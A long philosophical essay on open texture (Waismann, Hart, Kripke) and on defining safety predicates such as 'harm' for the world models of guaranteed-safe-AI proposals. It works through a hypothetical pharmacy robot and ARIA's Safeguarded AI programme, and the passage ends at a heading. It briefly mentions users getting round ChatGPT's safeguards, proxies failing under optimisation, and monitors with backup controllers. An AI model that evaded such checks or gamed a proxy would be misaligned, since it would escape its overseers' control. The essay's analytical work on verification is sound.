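# Open texture and the definition of safety predicates in AI world models

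## What is a safety specification, and what does it say about the world?

Several groups of researchers want to prove that an AI system is safe, much as engineers prove a microchip or a flight controller correct. A proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved. For a system that acts among people, that statement will contain words like "human", "harm" or "controlled substance", and somebody has to turn each of them into a condition that a computer can check. Some philosophers have argued since the 1940s that such words have open texture, meaning that a case may arise where neither established usage nor the facts settle whether the word applies. How much this weakens a proof depends on where the words appear in it.

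*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gathered several of these research agendas under one name, guaranteed safe AI. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They criticize current practice because tests can reveal a failure but cannot show that none remain. They point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

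The proposed alternative has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the world model's terms. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

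### A pharmacy robot

A hypothetical robot works in a hospital pharmacy, where it reads orders, fetches medicines from the shelves and hands them to patients. Under the hospital's two rules, the robot must not harm a human, and it must not hand out a controlled substance (a drug such as morphine, whose supply the law restricts) without a prescription. Before anyone can prove that the robot obeys these rules, they have to decide what the world consists of for this job, and they could start with six variables.

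| Variable | What it records |
|---|---|
| kind(x) | for each entity x in the hospital, whether it is a human or something else |
| health(x) | the health of x, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| item | the chemical compound that the robot is handing over, or "none" |
| recipient | the entity that takes it |
| prescriptions | all valid prescriptions, as pairs of a person and a compound |
| schedule | the list of compounds that the law controls |

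A state assigns a value to each of these variables at a given moment. The table is a small ontology, meaning the set of variables, objects and categories in which a model describes the world. The model cannot represent anything outside the table, such as the patient's mood or the price of the drug.

Unlike the other variables, health(x) is not measured directly by any instrument. The model infers it from pulse, blood tests and nurses' notes. This makes it a latent variable, a quantity that helps explain observations but is not itself observed.

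A predicate is a condition that is true or false of each state. The hospital's rules need a handful:

- Human(x): kind(x) = human
- Harmed(x): Human(x), and health(x) is below 0.5
- Controlled(c): c is on the schedule
- Prescribed(x, c): the pair (x, c) is among the prescriptions
- Illegal: item is not "none", Controlled(item) is true, and Prescribed(recipient, item) is false

The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary and only illustrates the form of the rule. A serious definition of harm would need much more than a cut-off.

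For that form there is a template. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI with Dalrymple as its first director. In the programme's founding thesis, ARIA (2024) gave a sample specification with the predicate "Harmed" in it. It puts a ceiling of one in ten thousand on the probability that someone comes to harm with the AI controller at work who would not have come to harm had the controller done nothing. Adapted to the pharmacy, with the drug rule added, it reads:

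P( ∃t ≤ T : Illegal(s(t)) ∨ ∃x ( Harmed(x, s(t)) ∧ ¬Harmed(x, s₀(t)) ) ) < 10⁻⁴

Here s(t) is the state at time t with the robot working, s₀(t) is the state at the same time if the robot had stayed idle and every other chance event had turned out the same, and T is the length of the period, say one day. The specification requires less than a one in ten thousand chance that, at some point during the day, the robot makes an illegal handover or someone is in a harmed state who would not have been in one had the robot stayed idle. The comparison with the idle robot matters in a hospital because many patients already have a health below 0.5 before the robot acts.

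The choice of predicate affects which robots meet the specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) revised the thesis and changed the sample predicate to "Injured". A patient who grows dependent on a painkiller has arguably been harmed but not injured, so a robot could meet a specification that forbids injury and fail one that forbids harm.

### Why a rule about outcomes needs a world model

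Some rules don't need any of this apparatus. Suppose the hospital requires only that the software never send the release command for a drug code on the restricted list unless the prescription database has returned a match. A verifier can check this by examining the program alone, because the rule refers only to the program's inputs and outputs. The same is true of adversarial robustness, the property that small deliberate distortions of an input do not change the output. ARIA acknowledges that such specifications cover some worthwhile properties, "but not any physical kind of safety".

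If a porter has put morphine in the saline drawer, the robot can obey the software rule and still hand morphine to a patient who has no prescription for it. The hospital cares about what is in the vial, so the variable item holds a compound rather than the code on a label. Harm is even further removed from the robot's inputs and outputs, because whether a dose hurts someone depends on allergies, kidney function and what else the person took that morning, none of which the robot's inputs and outputs include. A rule about outcomes therefore has to use predicates over the variables of a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues go further and suggest predicates over quantities that no sensor could report, such as how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome.

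The model only has to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. A more abstract set of states can make a rule easier to write and verify while making predictions less accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physics alone.

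### A guarantee relative to the model

An appendix to the paper defines the framework formally. A policy π is a rule that picks the system's next action, possibly at random, based on everything it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because some probabilities are unknown. For example, a patient may swallow the pills at once, save them or give them to a neighbour. If the modellers allow all three without guessing at probabilities, the verifier has to check the specification against each. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of policy and model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range. For the robot, ψ(π, m) would be the probability in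 the formula above, and the permitted range would be everything below 10⁻⁴.

All of these objects are mathematical. The certificate proves a fact about π and m, and that fact applies to the real hospital only to the extent that m describes the hospital correctly.

Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this dependence in a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and the robot takes 1,000 steps a day, this bound is about 90% for each day. The daily chance of a violation could therefore be as high as about 10%, far above the hospital's ceiling of one in ten thousand. To keep the contribution of model error below that ceiling, ε would have to be about one in ten million.

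To the objection that the world is too complicated to model, the authors mainly reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so a regulator can dispute them. They also want the model to represent its own uncertainty, and a monitor to watch for observations that contradict the model, so that a trustworthy backup controller can take over. I find no fault with this as a response to wrong predictions. But the calculation with ε assumes that each real situation corresponds to some definite state of the model, so that the prediction was either right or wrong. The rule that assigns situations to states, called the abstraction map, is not part of the proof, and somebody has to decide how it treats an entity that is neither clearly a human nor clearly something else.

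### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would provide if somebody carried it out successfully. The right-hand column applies these levels to the pharmacy.

| Level | Kind of specification | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The hospital switches the robot on |
| 1 | Human judges assess safety by intuition and preference | Pharmacists watch the robot for a month and give their verdict |
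| 2 | A rule in natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | A language model reads "do not harm patients" and blocks or allows each handover |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | The predicate Illegal, as defined above |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks tie some human concepts to physical states | The same formula, with a trained network in place of Harmed |
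| 5 | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts, all of which humans have audited | AI drafts clauses on overdose, allergy and drug interactions, and pharmacists audit them |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express | Experts write out a full definition of harm |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The pharmacy needs no rules of its own |

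The robot's drug rule is at level 3 because lawyers and chemists have already drawn up the lists. Its harm rule has to go to level 6, or else to level 4, where a learned predicate (one that a trained network computes) replaces the written definition.

At the lower end, writing safety specifications is ordinary engineering, and designers of automated controllers routinely do it for collision avoidance or for keeping a drone inside a safe region. Specifications are harder to write for systems that work in open-ended settings. The paper's example is a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Formalising that requirement would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract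 beliefs from a neural network. The paper also states that "'harm' is a vague predicate, in the sense that there are edge-cases" on which people disagree.

A term is vague when its boundaries are unclear in known kinds of case. For example, it may be unclear whether an hour of drowsiness after a correct dose counts as harm. A hospital can settle such questions by choosing a cut-off, like the 0.5 above, and accepting some arbitrary results. Open texture is a separate problem because it concerns kinds of case that nobody had in mind when they chose the cut-off, and the paper's remark does not cover it.

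The same words appear in applications that the paper describes. A household robot must ensure "no harm comes to humans", and a screening system for laboratories must reject any genetic sequence that someone could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage human health. One alternative is to specify a proxy, a quantity that is easier to define and normally correlates with harm. A hospital might use silence from the bedside alarms. The paper warns that such a correlation tends to break once a capable system optimises for the proxy, and concludes that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable. It defends the proposal on the grounds that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of formal objective and so share the difficulty, and that AI systems could help by generating cases on which two candidate specifications disagree.

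### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, the largest public test of these ideas, has moved away from words that are hard to define. The programme, which now has a budget of £59 million, was set up to build a "gatekeeper", the term used in its first thesis for AI that works out the consequences of another AI system's actions and lets it operate only within agreed specifications. One stated aim was to challenge the view that no formal specification can capture real-world safety. The candidate applications included electricity grids, clinical trials and robots in human environments.

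In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting the specialised team it had planned to fund and put its effort into a broader toolkit for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. The proposed main demonstration became a formally verified firewall. In May 2026 the new director, Ammann, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. It moves £18 million from machine learning to the toolkit, and in it Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped its planned second round of physical applications and is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The programme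 ends in late 2027.

Safety predicates are easier to write for cybersecurity. They refer to things like memory addresses and access rights, which engineers built, unlike the category of harm. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes the attack surface of code running on hardware as "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable", and leaves out attacks that work by deceiving people. ARIA still warns that verification removes bugs only relative to a specification, which may be incomplete, and it is funding a separate team to attack the verified systems.

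Meanwhile, proofs have become much easier to produce. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, once took about 27 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Ammann expects that as proof search grows, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The revised thesis still lists an upper bound on the probability of "a harmful outcome" as an example of what a specification might contain.

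## What is open texture, and do all empirical concepts have it?

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who had moved to Oxford, introduced the idea of open texture at a symposium in July 1945, in a reply to a paper by Donald MacKinnon. The reply appears in a later collection of his papers as *Verifiability* (1968). He called the idea *Porosität der Begriffe* in German, meaning the porosity of concepts. According to Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* (2023), William Kneale, who also spoke that day, suggested the English term.

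Waismann was arguing against verificationism, the Vienna Circle's doctrine that a statement has meaning only if observation could show it to be true or false. He had belonged to the Circle, a group of science-minded philosophers led by Moritz Schlick. Schlick went further and identified the meaning of a statement with the method of verifying it. On that view, a statement about a physical object should be equivalent to some list of statements about what people would see, hear and feel. Such a list resembles a safety predicate because both replace an ordinary word with conditions that should hold exactly when the word applies.

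### The cat and the gold

Waismann's main example is the statement "There is a cat next door". Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote the passage at length, and the argument runs as follows:

1. If verificationism is right, some list of observations amounts to there being a cat next door.
2. Suppose that someone goes next door and makes every observation on the list. The animal looks like a cat, feels like a cat and purrs.
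3. The same animal could later grow to a gigantic size, or come back to life after dying.
4. Nobody would then know whether to call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. More observation would not help, because people have never had a rule for such an animal.
5. The list therefore did not amount to there being a cat next door. A longer list that excludes giants and revivals would deal with this animal, but some other surprise could defeat the longer list.

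Waismann argued that scientific terms have open texture, as everyday words like "cat" do. His example was gold, which scientists could identify by the characteristic lines in its spectrum. He imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but emits a new kind of radiation. To the objection that such things do not happen, he replied that "they might happen, and that is enough". People define gold in the respects that matter to them, such as how it differs from alloys, and overlook the others. He concluded that definitions of such terms are "always corrigible or emendable".

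His other cases include a friend who vanishes when you go to shake his hand and reappears seconds later, and a creature that looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only a hand's span tall. J. L. Austin, another Oxford philosopher, made the same point at about the same time with a goldfinch that explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. Austin wrote that in such a case "we don't know what to say".

Waismann claimed that most empirical concepts, those people apply on the basis of experience, have open texture, but he exempted mathematical concepts. Once someone has given the sides and angles of a triangle, no discovery can cast doubt on whether it is a triangle. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) also cites Waismann's example of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody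 can check the conjecture by going through all the numbers, yet "even", "prime" and "sum" have exact definitions. A statement can therefore be impossible to check completely even when all its terms are exact.

Margalit concludes in *Open Texture* that complete verifiability cannot be the test of whether a sentence has meaning. This leaves room for weaker forms of verificationism. A. J. Ayer, for instance, required only that a person know which observations would lead them to accept a statement, and everybody knows which observations would lead them to accept that there is a cat next door. Waismann himself suggested that observations strengthen or weaken empirical statements rather than prove or disprove them.

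### Must there always be another surprise?

Each example is persuasive, but the general claim that any definition of an empirical concept leaves some possible case open needs its own argument. Waismann offered one. In Ogleznev's reconstruction, no description of a physical thing is ever complete, so people cannot completely define their terms, and therefore cannot conclusively verify statements that use them. Waismann described the size, shape, colour, tissue, bones and cells of his own hand, and however far he went, he could have added another detail.

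This does not fully establish his conclusion. Most details one could add to the description of a hand have no bearing on whether it is a hand. A new detail produces an open case only if it is both unforeseen and relevant, and the length of the list does not guarantee that it contains such a detail. Imocrante and Zanetti (2020), in *Why Open Texture?*, raise the related problem that explaining open texture by the incompleteness of descriptions is circular if descriptions are incomplete because their words have open texture. They consider other explanations, including the idea that every definition implicitly assumes normal conditions that nobody can fully spell out, but find that this one threatens to be circular in the same way. They leave the question open.

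The claim that all empirical concepts have open texture rests mainly on examples, and on how easily people produce new ones for each word they consider. This is decent evidence that most empirical concepts have it, which is all that Waismann claimed, but objectors may still hope to find exceptions.

### A precise formulation

Shapiro and Roberts define a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object a such that nothing in the established use of P or in the non-linguistic facts determines whether P holds of a. Established use includes ordinary conversation and every attempt to stipulate what P means. This definition doesn't depend on what people can find out, though Waismann's talk of verification makes open texture sound as if it does.

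In symbols, let D stand for "established use and the facts together determine that". Then P has open texture if

◇∃a ( ¬D P(a) ∧ ¬D ¬P(a) )

where ◇ means "it is possible that". Such an a gives rise to an undetermined case, a situation in which the predicate has no right answer. The ◇ is important because it allows a word to have open texture even if use and facts settle its application to everything that has ever existed. "Cat" may be such a word.

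The formula also covers ordinary vagueness, since a man of middling height may be neither determinately tall nor determinately not tall. Shapiro and Roberts see no need to decide whether open texture is a kind of vagueness or the reverse, but anyone who has to write definitions needs to distinguish the two. Imocrante and Zanetti do this with a refinement from the philosopher Fenner Tanswell: *a* must fall outside the range of cases to which people normally apply the word.

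Open texture is easy to confuse with four other sources of doubt or incompleteness:

| | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Is a man of 1.80 metres tall? | A cut-off, such as 1.835 metres |
| Ambiguity | "Bring the tablet to room 4" could refer to a pill or a computer | Asking what the speaker meant |
| Incomplete description | Nobody can list every fact about Waismann's hand | Nothing needs to, because it is plainly a hand |
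| Ignorance | A ring may be gold or gilded brass | A chemical test |
| Open texture | A cat comes back from the dead | A decision about how to use "cat" from now on |

Waismann held that more accurate rules can remove vagueness but not open texture, because people know where a vague word needs more precision, but not where an open-textured word does. A single word may have both problems. Suppose a committee fixes the exact number of hairs below which a person is bald. Tanswell asks how the committee would then classify a person with two heads, one hairy and one not.

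Schloeder argues in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* that adding a third truth value, "neither true nor false", misdescribes undetermined cases. A predicate with three values has two sharp boundaries instead of one, and "neither" becomes the correct answer for a new case. But before anyone had thought about the case, established use had not settled on "neither" any more than on "true" or "false". A designer may still have good reasons to add a third value, but that would be a new decision rather than a report of what the word already meant.

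### "Mother" and the failure of a presupposition

Simon Blackburn's *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy* gives an example of open texture that, unlike the giant cat, has actually occurred. "Mother" is not a vague word, and for most of history it caused little trouble in practice. Then reproductive medicine made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, a second to carry the foetus and a third to bring up the child. Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which of them is the "real" mother, because the word was never meant to distinguish between them.

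Shapiro and Roberts attribute the problem to a presupposition in the normal use of "mother", that the woman who produces the egg is also the woman who gives birth. As long as this held, nobody had to choose between defining "mother" by genes and defining it by pregnancy, because both definitions picked out the same women. Past usage fits both definitions equally well, so it cannot favour either of them now. Waismann's cat example works in the same way, because people assume that cats stay roughly cat-sized and that dead cats stay dead. Many of the known instances of open texture come from a failed presupposition, though Shapiro and Roberts do not claim that all instances do.

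When such a case turns up, people can decide it one way or the other, let the word take on more than one meaning and rely on context, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother" and "biological mother". Judges and legislators may have excellent reasons for preferring one of these options, such as the welfare of the child or the contracts that the adults signed. Schloeder argues that the prior meaning of "mother" is not one of those reasons. The new terms have their own presuppositions, so some open texture remains.

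The example of "mother" suggests a way to find some undetermined cases in advance. When a word depends on several features that have always occurred together, we can ask whether it would still apply if only some of them were present. This won't find every undetermined case, because it only works for presuppositions that somebody has noticed.

### Vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart introduced the idea to lawyers in *The Concept of Law* (1961), crediting Waismann for the term. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words in rules have "a core of certainty and a penumbra of doubt", and that the rule does not settle cases in the penumbra, so a judge has to choose. He also thought lawmakers should not want a rule detailed enough to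 settle every case in advance, because they would be deciding cases before they knew what was at stake.

Legal scholars disagree about whether Hart's open texture is Waismann's idea. Thornton argues that it is not, because Waismann's examples involve a word with clear boundaries that becomes doubtful after some freakish event, while Hart's roller skates are a plain case of vagueness. Hart's remarks do not settle the matter. In a 1988 interview he spoke of the open-textured character of many legal rules, as though it were a property of the rules themselves. In a 1991 letter to the legal philosopher Brian Bix, he denied that he had meant anything peculiar to statutes and described open texture as a feature of any language that classifies things by general terms.

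Zeifert (2020) argues in *Rethinking Hart* that Waismann and Hart described the same phenomenon in different degrees. Waismann never said how unforeseeable a case has to be, and one of his examples is the ordinary word "intelligent". Their different aims explain much of the remaining difference between them. Waismann needed bizarre counterexamples because a verificationist could answer an ordinary one by adding to the list of observations. Hart was arguing against formalists, who believed that rules decide cases more or less mechanically, so he needed only ordinary doubtful cases, such as whether roller skates count as vehicles.

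Zeifert is right that no sharp line separates the two, but the difference matters to anyone writing a rule. Bicycles and roller skates existed in 1961, so a careful park authority could have listed them. Ogleznev adds Segways and hoverboards, which did not exist then and so could not have been listed. Better drafting could settle most of Hart's examples, while Waismann's argument is about the cases that would remain.

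### Does nature settle what gold is?

The most powerful objection comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who in the 1970s gave a new account of natural-kind terms, words such as "gold" and "water" that aim to pick out categories existing in nature. On the older view, which Waismann's argument presupposes, speakers apply "gold" by means of a definition, and the definition may run out. On Kripke's view the reference of the word does not depend on a definition. It works roughly like this:

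1. Someone points at some samples and introduces the word for "that kind of thing". Kripke compares this to a baptism.
2. The word then refers to whatever has the same inner constitution as the samples, even if nobody knows what that constitution is.
3. Scientists later find out. In the case of gold it is atomic number 79, meaning that each atom has 79 protons in its nucleus.
4. Gold is therefore necessarily the element with atomic number 79, and always was, although nobody could have known it without investigation.

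Waismann's radioactive metal now looks much less puzzling, because he mistook a gap in people's knowledge for a gap in the concept of gold. A chemist can settle whether the metal is gold by counting the protons in its atoms. It is gold if each atom has 79, and otherwise it is not, however convincing it looks. If it passes, people have learned something new about gold. Gold-198, a radioactive form of the metal that doctors have used to treat cancer, passes this test, and nobody hesitates to call it gold.

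Kripke's account also explains, better than Waismann's, why people who took pyrite for gold before anyone had heard of protons seem to have been mistaken by the standard of their own word. If "gold" already referred to a definite kind, they had misidentified it. Their mistake is harder to explain if chemists merely amended the definition later. Kripke's account also lets scientists of different centuries disagree about the same substance, where otherwise they might only be using one word in different senses.

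### The lead that was and was not lead

The first step is a problem because any sample belongs to many kinds at once. A gold ring is a piece of jewellery, a metal, an element and a particular isotope (a form of an element whose atoms all have the same number of neutrons). Pointing at the ring does not settle which of these "that kind" means. Defenders of the theory have two main answers. Some add a little description to the baptism, such as "that kind of soft, ductile metal". Others hold that the word attaches to whichever property explains most of the sample's other properties.

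Schloeder tests these answers against the history of chemistry. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table contained over forty distinct substances. Those sharing a place differed in atomic weight but could not be separated chemically. One of them, then called Radium G, is the end product of radium's decay. Its calculated atomic weight was about 206, compared with 207.1 for ordinary lead, but the two were chemically the same. Chemists disagreed about whether Radium G was lead. Soddy's colleague Alexander Russell called it a different element that happened to be inseparable from lead. Soddy wrote that such end products should be "lead", but in another paper that year he called the substances in a single place distinct elements.

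For about a decade chemists used both ways of speaking, then settled on one element with several isotopes, apparently because it was convenient. Schloeder finds no sign in the publications of the time that anyone argued over what "lead" really meant. This would be strange if Kripke's theory were true, because "lead" would already have referred to everything with 82 protons, including Radium G. Chemists who preferred Russell's wording would have been redefining a word to avoid an inconvenient fact. Schloeder concludes that, since they did nothing improper, there was no such fact and the choice was open.

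The evidence here is largely what the sources do not say, which could be explained in more than one way. A defender of Kripke can point out that atomic number explains how an element reacts, and that on Kripke's theory, explanatory properties of this sort determine what a word refers to. But atomic weight also explained real differences, and chemists could have counted Radium G as a separate element without making any false predictions. The episode makes it hard to believe that the first people to name lead had already decided the question.

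Biology has similar cases. In 1996 a group of biologists announced that the guinea pig is not a rodent, because every ancestor it shared with mice and rats also seemed to be an ancestor of primates. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte noted that they could equally have counted primates as rodents, or dropped "rodent" as a scientific category. The earlier use of the word did not favour any of these options. Taxonomists have since classified guinea pigs as rodents again.

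Shapiro and Roberts take no side on whether nature comes divided into kinds. Even if it does, they say, someone must still determine which words people intend as names for those kinds, and intentions vary. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a botanist groups them with oranges, and neither is mistaken. They also observe that physics and chemistry deal only with worlds that share the basic laws of this one. Even a perfect scientific category may not cover cases that break those laws.

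This restriction is harmless for a safety specification, because a robot will never encounter a metal that violates the laws of physics. Waismann seems to be right that the original use of "lead" and "gold" left choices open, so the natural-kind reply does not refute him. But once chemists define these words by atomic number, they have a boundary that holds for every substance a pharmacy or factory is likely to handle, so the reply is largely sound as practical advice about chemical elements.

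### A boundary that nobody can know

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, defended a more sweeping view, epistemicism, in his book *Vagueness* (1994). It holds that even the vaguest word has an exact boundary, so a single grain separates a heap from a collection too small to be one, though people cannot find out which one. The boundary depends on how everybody uses the word, in a way too complicated to trace. If usage had been slightly different, the boundary would have been elsewhere, so a speaker who named the right grain would have done so only by luck.

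The main argument for this view is logical. Suppose that "This is a cat" is neither true nor false. The sentence is true if the animal is a cat and false if it is not. So the animal neither is a cat nor isn't one, which is a contradiction. If the reasoning is sound, it applies to Waismann's giant as much as to heaps. The giant would then either be a cat or not be one, and open texture would be a kind of ignorance.

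Anyone who believes in open texture can escape this argument only by giving up the principle that connects the truth of a sentence with what it describes, or by revising the logic that produces the contradiction. Philosophers have worked out ways to do each, but all of them have awkward consequences.

Epistemicism also has a problem, and it is worse for open texture than for vagueness. People have applied "heap" to piles of every size, so a boundary could somehow emerge from that usage. But before egg donation, usage of "mother" fitted the woman who provides the egg exactly as well as the woman who gives birth, so it is unclear what could have placed a boundary between them. An epistemicist might say that a word does not apply unless usage has made it apply. On that rule neither woman is the mother, and the child has none. An epistemicist can accept this result, but it is hard to see it as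 a discovery about what the word meant all along.

Even if epistemicism were true, it would not help anyone write a safety predicate, because a verifier cannot use a boundary that nobody knows. The predicate's author would still have to draw a line, and that line could be wrong without anyone being able to find out. If there is no hidden boundary, the author's line may be a bad choice for other reasons, but it cannot be wrong in this way.

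### Do people change the concept or swap it?

*Open Texture of Concepts* (2018), an article in the Slovak journal *Filozofia*, questions whether Waismann described his own examples correctly. It draws on the Czech logician Pavel Tichý, who held that a concept is a fixed abstract object that cannot expand or acquire new members. The article separates distinctive concepts, which people use to tell cats or gold from other things, from scientific concepts, which concern what cats or gold essentially are. On this account, when the giant cat appears, people replace one distinctive concept with another that has a similar content and the same name. Both correspond to the same scientific concept, whose essence has not changed.

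This description is tidier, and it fits formal predicates well. A predicate in a world model is a fixed mathematical object, so when an unforeseen case turns up, the only option is to write a different one. But people still have to choose among several replacement concepts, some of which include the giant and some of which do not. Nothing in how they used the word "cat" before the decision determines which one is the proper successor. Only the unchanged scientific concept could determine that, and then the argument depends on the natural-kind reply and has the same limits. "Mother", for example, has no single scientific concept behind it that could settle how the word applies to new cases.

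### Wittgenstein's chair

Waismann had worked with Ludwig Wittgenstein for years, and his example of the vanishing friend closely resembles a passage in section 80 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone says "There is a chair", walks over to fetch it and sees it disappear. They conclude that it was an illusion, but a few moments later the chair is back and they can touch it. Wittgenstein asks whether we have rules that say whether to call such a thing a chair. We don't, and he asks whether we miss them. His point is that people can use "chair" meaningfully without a rule for every possible situation.

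Wittgenstein's *Investigations* came out in 1953, eight years after Waismann's symposium, but *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (Ben-Yami, 2025) shows that Waismann had access to drafts and heard Wittgenstein present related ideas. Ben-Yami also thinks Wittgenstein's original is better than Waismann's adaptation, partly because Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. This criticism is fair, since Waismann's text moves back and forth between being certain that something is a cat and having a rule for "cat". Shapiro and Roberts's definition avoids this problem because it refers only to what use and facts determine, not to what anyone can verify.

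Ben-Yami also objects that Waismann seems to think that only definitions draw boundaries. Children learn "chair" from examples and corrections, and the word they learn excludes tables. Shapiro and Roberts can again answer him, because established use in their sense includes boundaries learned this way. But if practice can draw boundaries without a definition, showing that every definition has gaps doesn't prove that the concept has them. One also has to show that people's practice as a whole leaves the same cases unsettled, which is plausible for the vanishing chair and for "mother".

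The last of these complaints concerns Waismann's remark that open texture is "something like possibility of vagueness" and his account of vagueness as a fluctuating use of a word. Ben-Yami rejects both, and Schloeder's work supports rejecting the first. A vague word has a smooth transition from clear cases to clear non-cases, but there is no such transition from mothers to women who are not mothers. When egg donation arrived, "mother" acquired several incompatible extensions, each fairly sharp. None of this counts against the existence of open texture, and Ben-Yami concludes that philosophers should keep the concept and use it as Wittgenstein did.

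Section 80 counts against alarm about open texture in everyday speech, where people manage well because they can stop and talk when a chair vanishes. Shapiro and Roberts make a related distinction between clarity and precision. A word is clear if it is well defined in the situations where people actually use it, and precise if it is well defined in every possible situation. They think conversation needs only clarity, and that hardly any words outside mathematics are precise. A formal predicate is applied without such discussion, so it depends more on its author having thought of the right situations.

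### From gold to harm

Of all these objections, only the natural-kind reply offers a practical way to settle new cases, so it matters which words in a specification it could cover. The best candidates are names of chemical compounds, which the pharmacy robot's drug rule relies on. Morphine's molecular structure explains its melting point, solubility and effect on pain, and chemists would agree on whether almost any vial contains it. A few choices like Soddy's remain, such as whether a molecule still counts as morphine when heavier isotopes replace some of its hydrogen atoms, but chemists can identify these choices and make them once. Researchers studying natural latents hope to do something similar for a wider range of words by working out mathematically which concepts any accurate model of the world would share.

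"Controlled substance" is a different sort of term, even though every controlled substance is a chemical. Heroin and cocaine share no structure that makes them controlled. They are controlled because a legislature listed them, and only the statute determines what else is controlled.

"Human" falls in between. Biologists can tell human tissue from that of any other living species, and a hospital will rarely need more than that. But the guinea pig example shows that even biological categories leave choices open. Unlike biologists, a hospital also uses the word to decide whom it must not hurt. A sample of human cells in a dish is biologically human, but nobody thinks the robot must protect the sample as it protects a patient.

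The reply fails for "harm". Kripke's theory requires the things named in a baptism to share an inner constitution that scientists can discover. To baptize "harm", someone would have to point at a broken leg, an addiction, a ruined reputation and an infection that the patient has not yet noticed, and name "that kind of thing". These have no such constitution in common, so the baptism fails.

Ordinary speakers also have no group of experts to defer to about harm in the way they defer to chemists about gold. A toxicologist can establish that a dose of chemotherapy will damage the patient's nerves, but has no special authority on whether the treatment harms the patient. That depends on what would have happened without it, what the patient agreed to, and how much the patient values another year of life against the use of their hands. People also classify harms for different purposes, so an insurer,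 a surgeon and a criminal court may reasonably classify the same scar differently, much as the cook and the botanist do the tomato.

Physical damage to the body is the nearest thing to a natural kind in this area, and the sample specification of the Safeguarded AI programme moves towards it by changing "Harmed" to "Injured". Tissue damage is easier to define because it leaves out so much of what people mean by harm. The broader concept rests on bodily damage, suffering, and the frustration of what a person wants, which often occur together. They already occur separately in familiar cases, such as a painless tumour or a tattoo, and new technology could separate them further, as it separated the parts of motherhood. Suppose a drug leaves a patient permanently content but slowly removes all the patient's former ambitions, and the patient, once on the drug, is glad to have taken it. Doctors could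 describe the patient completely, including every neuron, and still disagree about whether the drug had done any harm.

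## Does defining a word formally remove its open texture?

Defining a word formally removes its open texture inside the model. Let S be the set of all states that the pharmacy's six variables allow. A predicate P on S is a function that returns true or false for every member of S. Open texture, as Shapiro and Roberts define it, requires a possible object for which nothing determines whether P holds, and S contains no such object. Waismann could have accepted this, because he exempted mathematical concepts from open texture, and a predicate on S is a mathematical concept.

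A formal definition of harm is useful because two pharmacists who disagree about harm can still agree on what the formula implies for a given state, and anyone who dislikes a verdict can point to the clause that produced it. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith is sceptical about proving programs correct, but he grants that the attempt makes people spell out the model behind a program, which often exposes mistakes.

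The formula applies to states in S, but hospital staff need to know about patients, who are not members of S. Only the abstraction map connects patients to states, and somebody has to design that map.

### How the doubt returns

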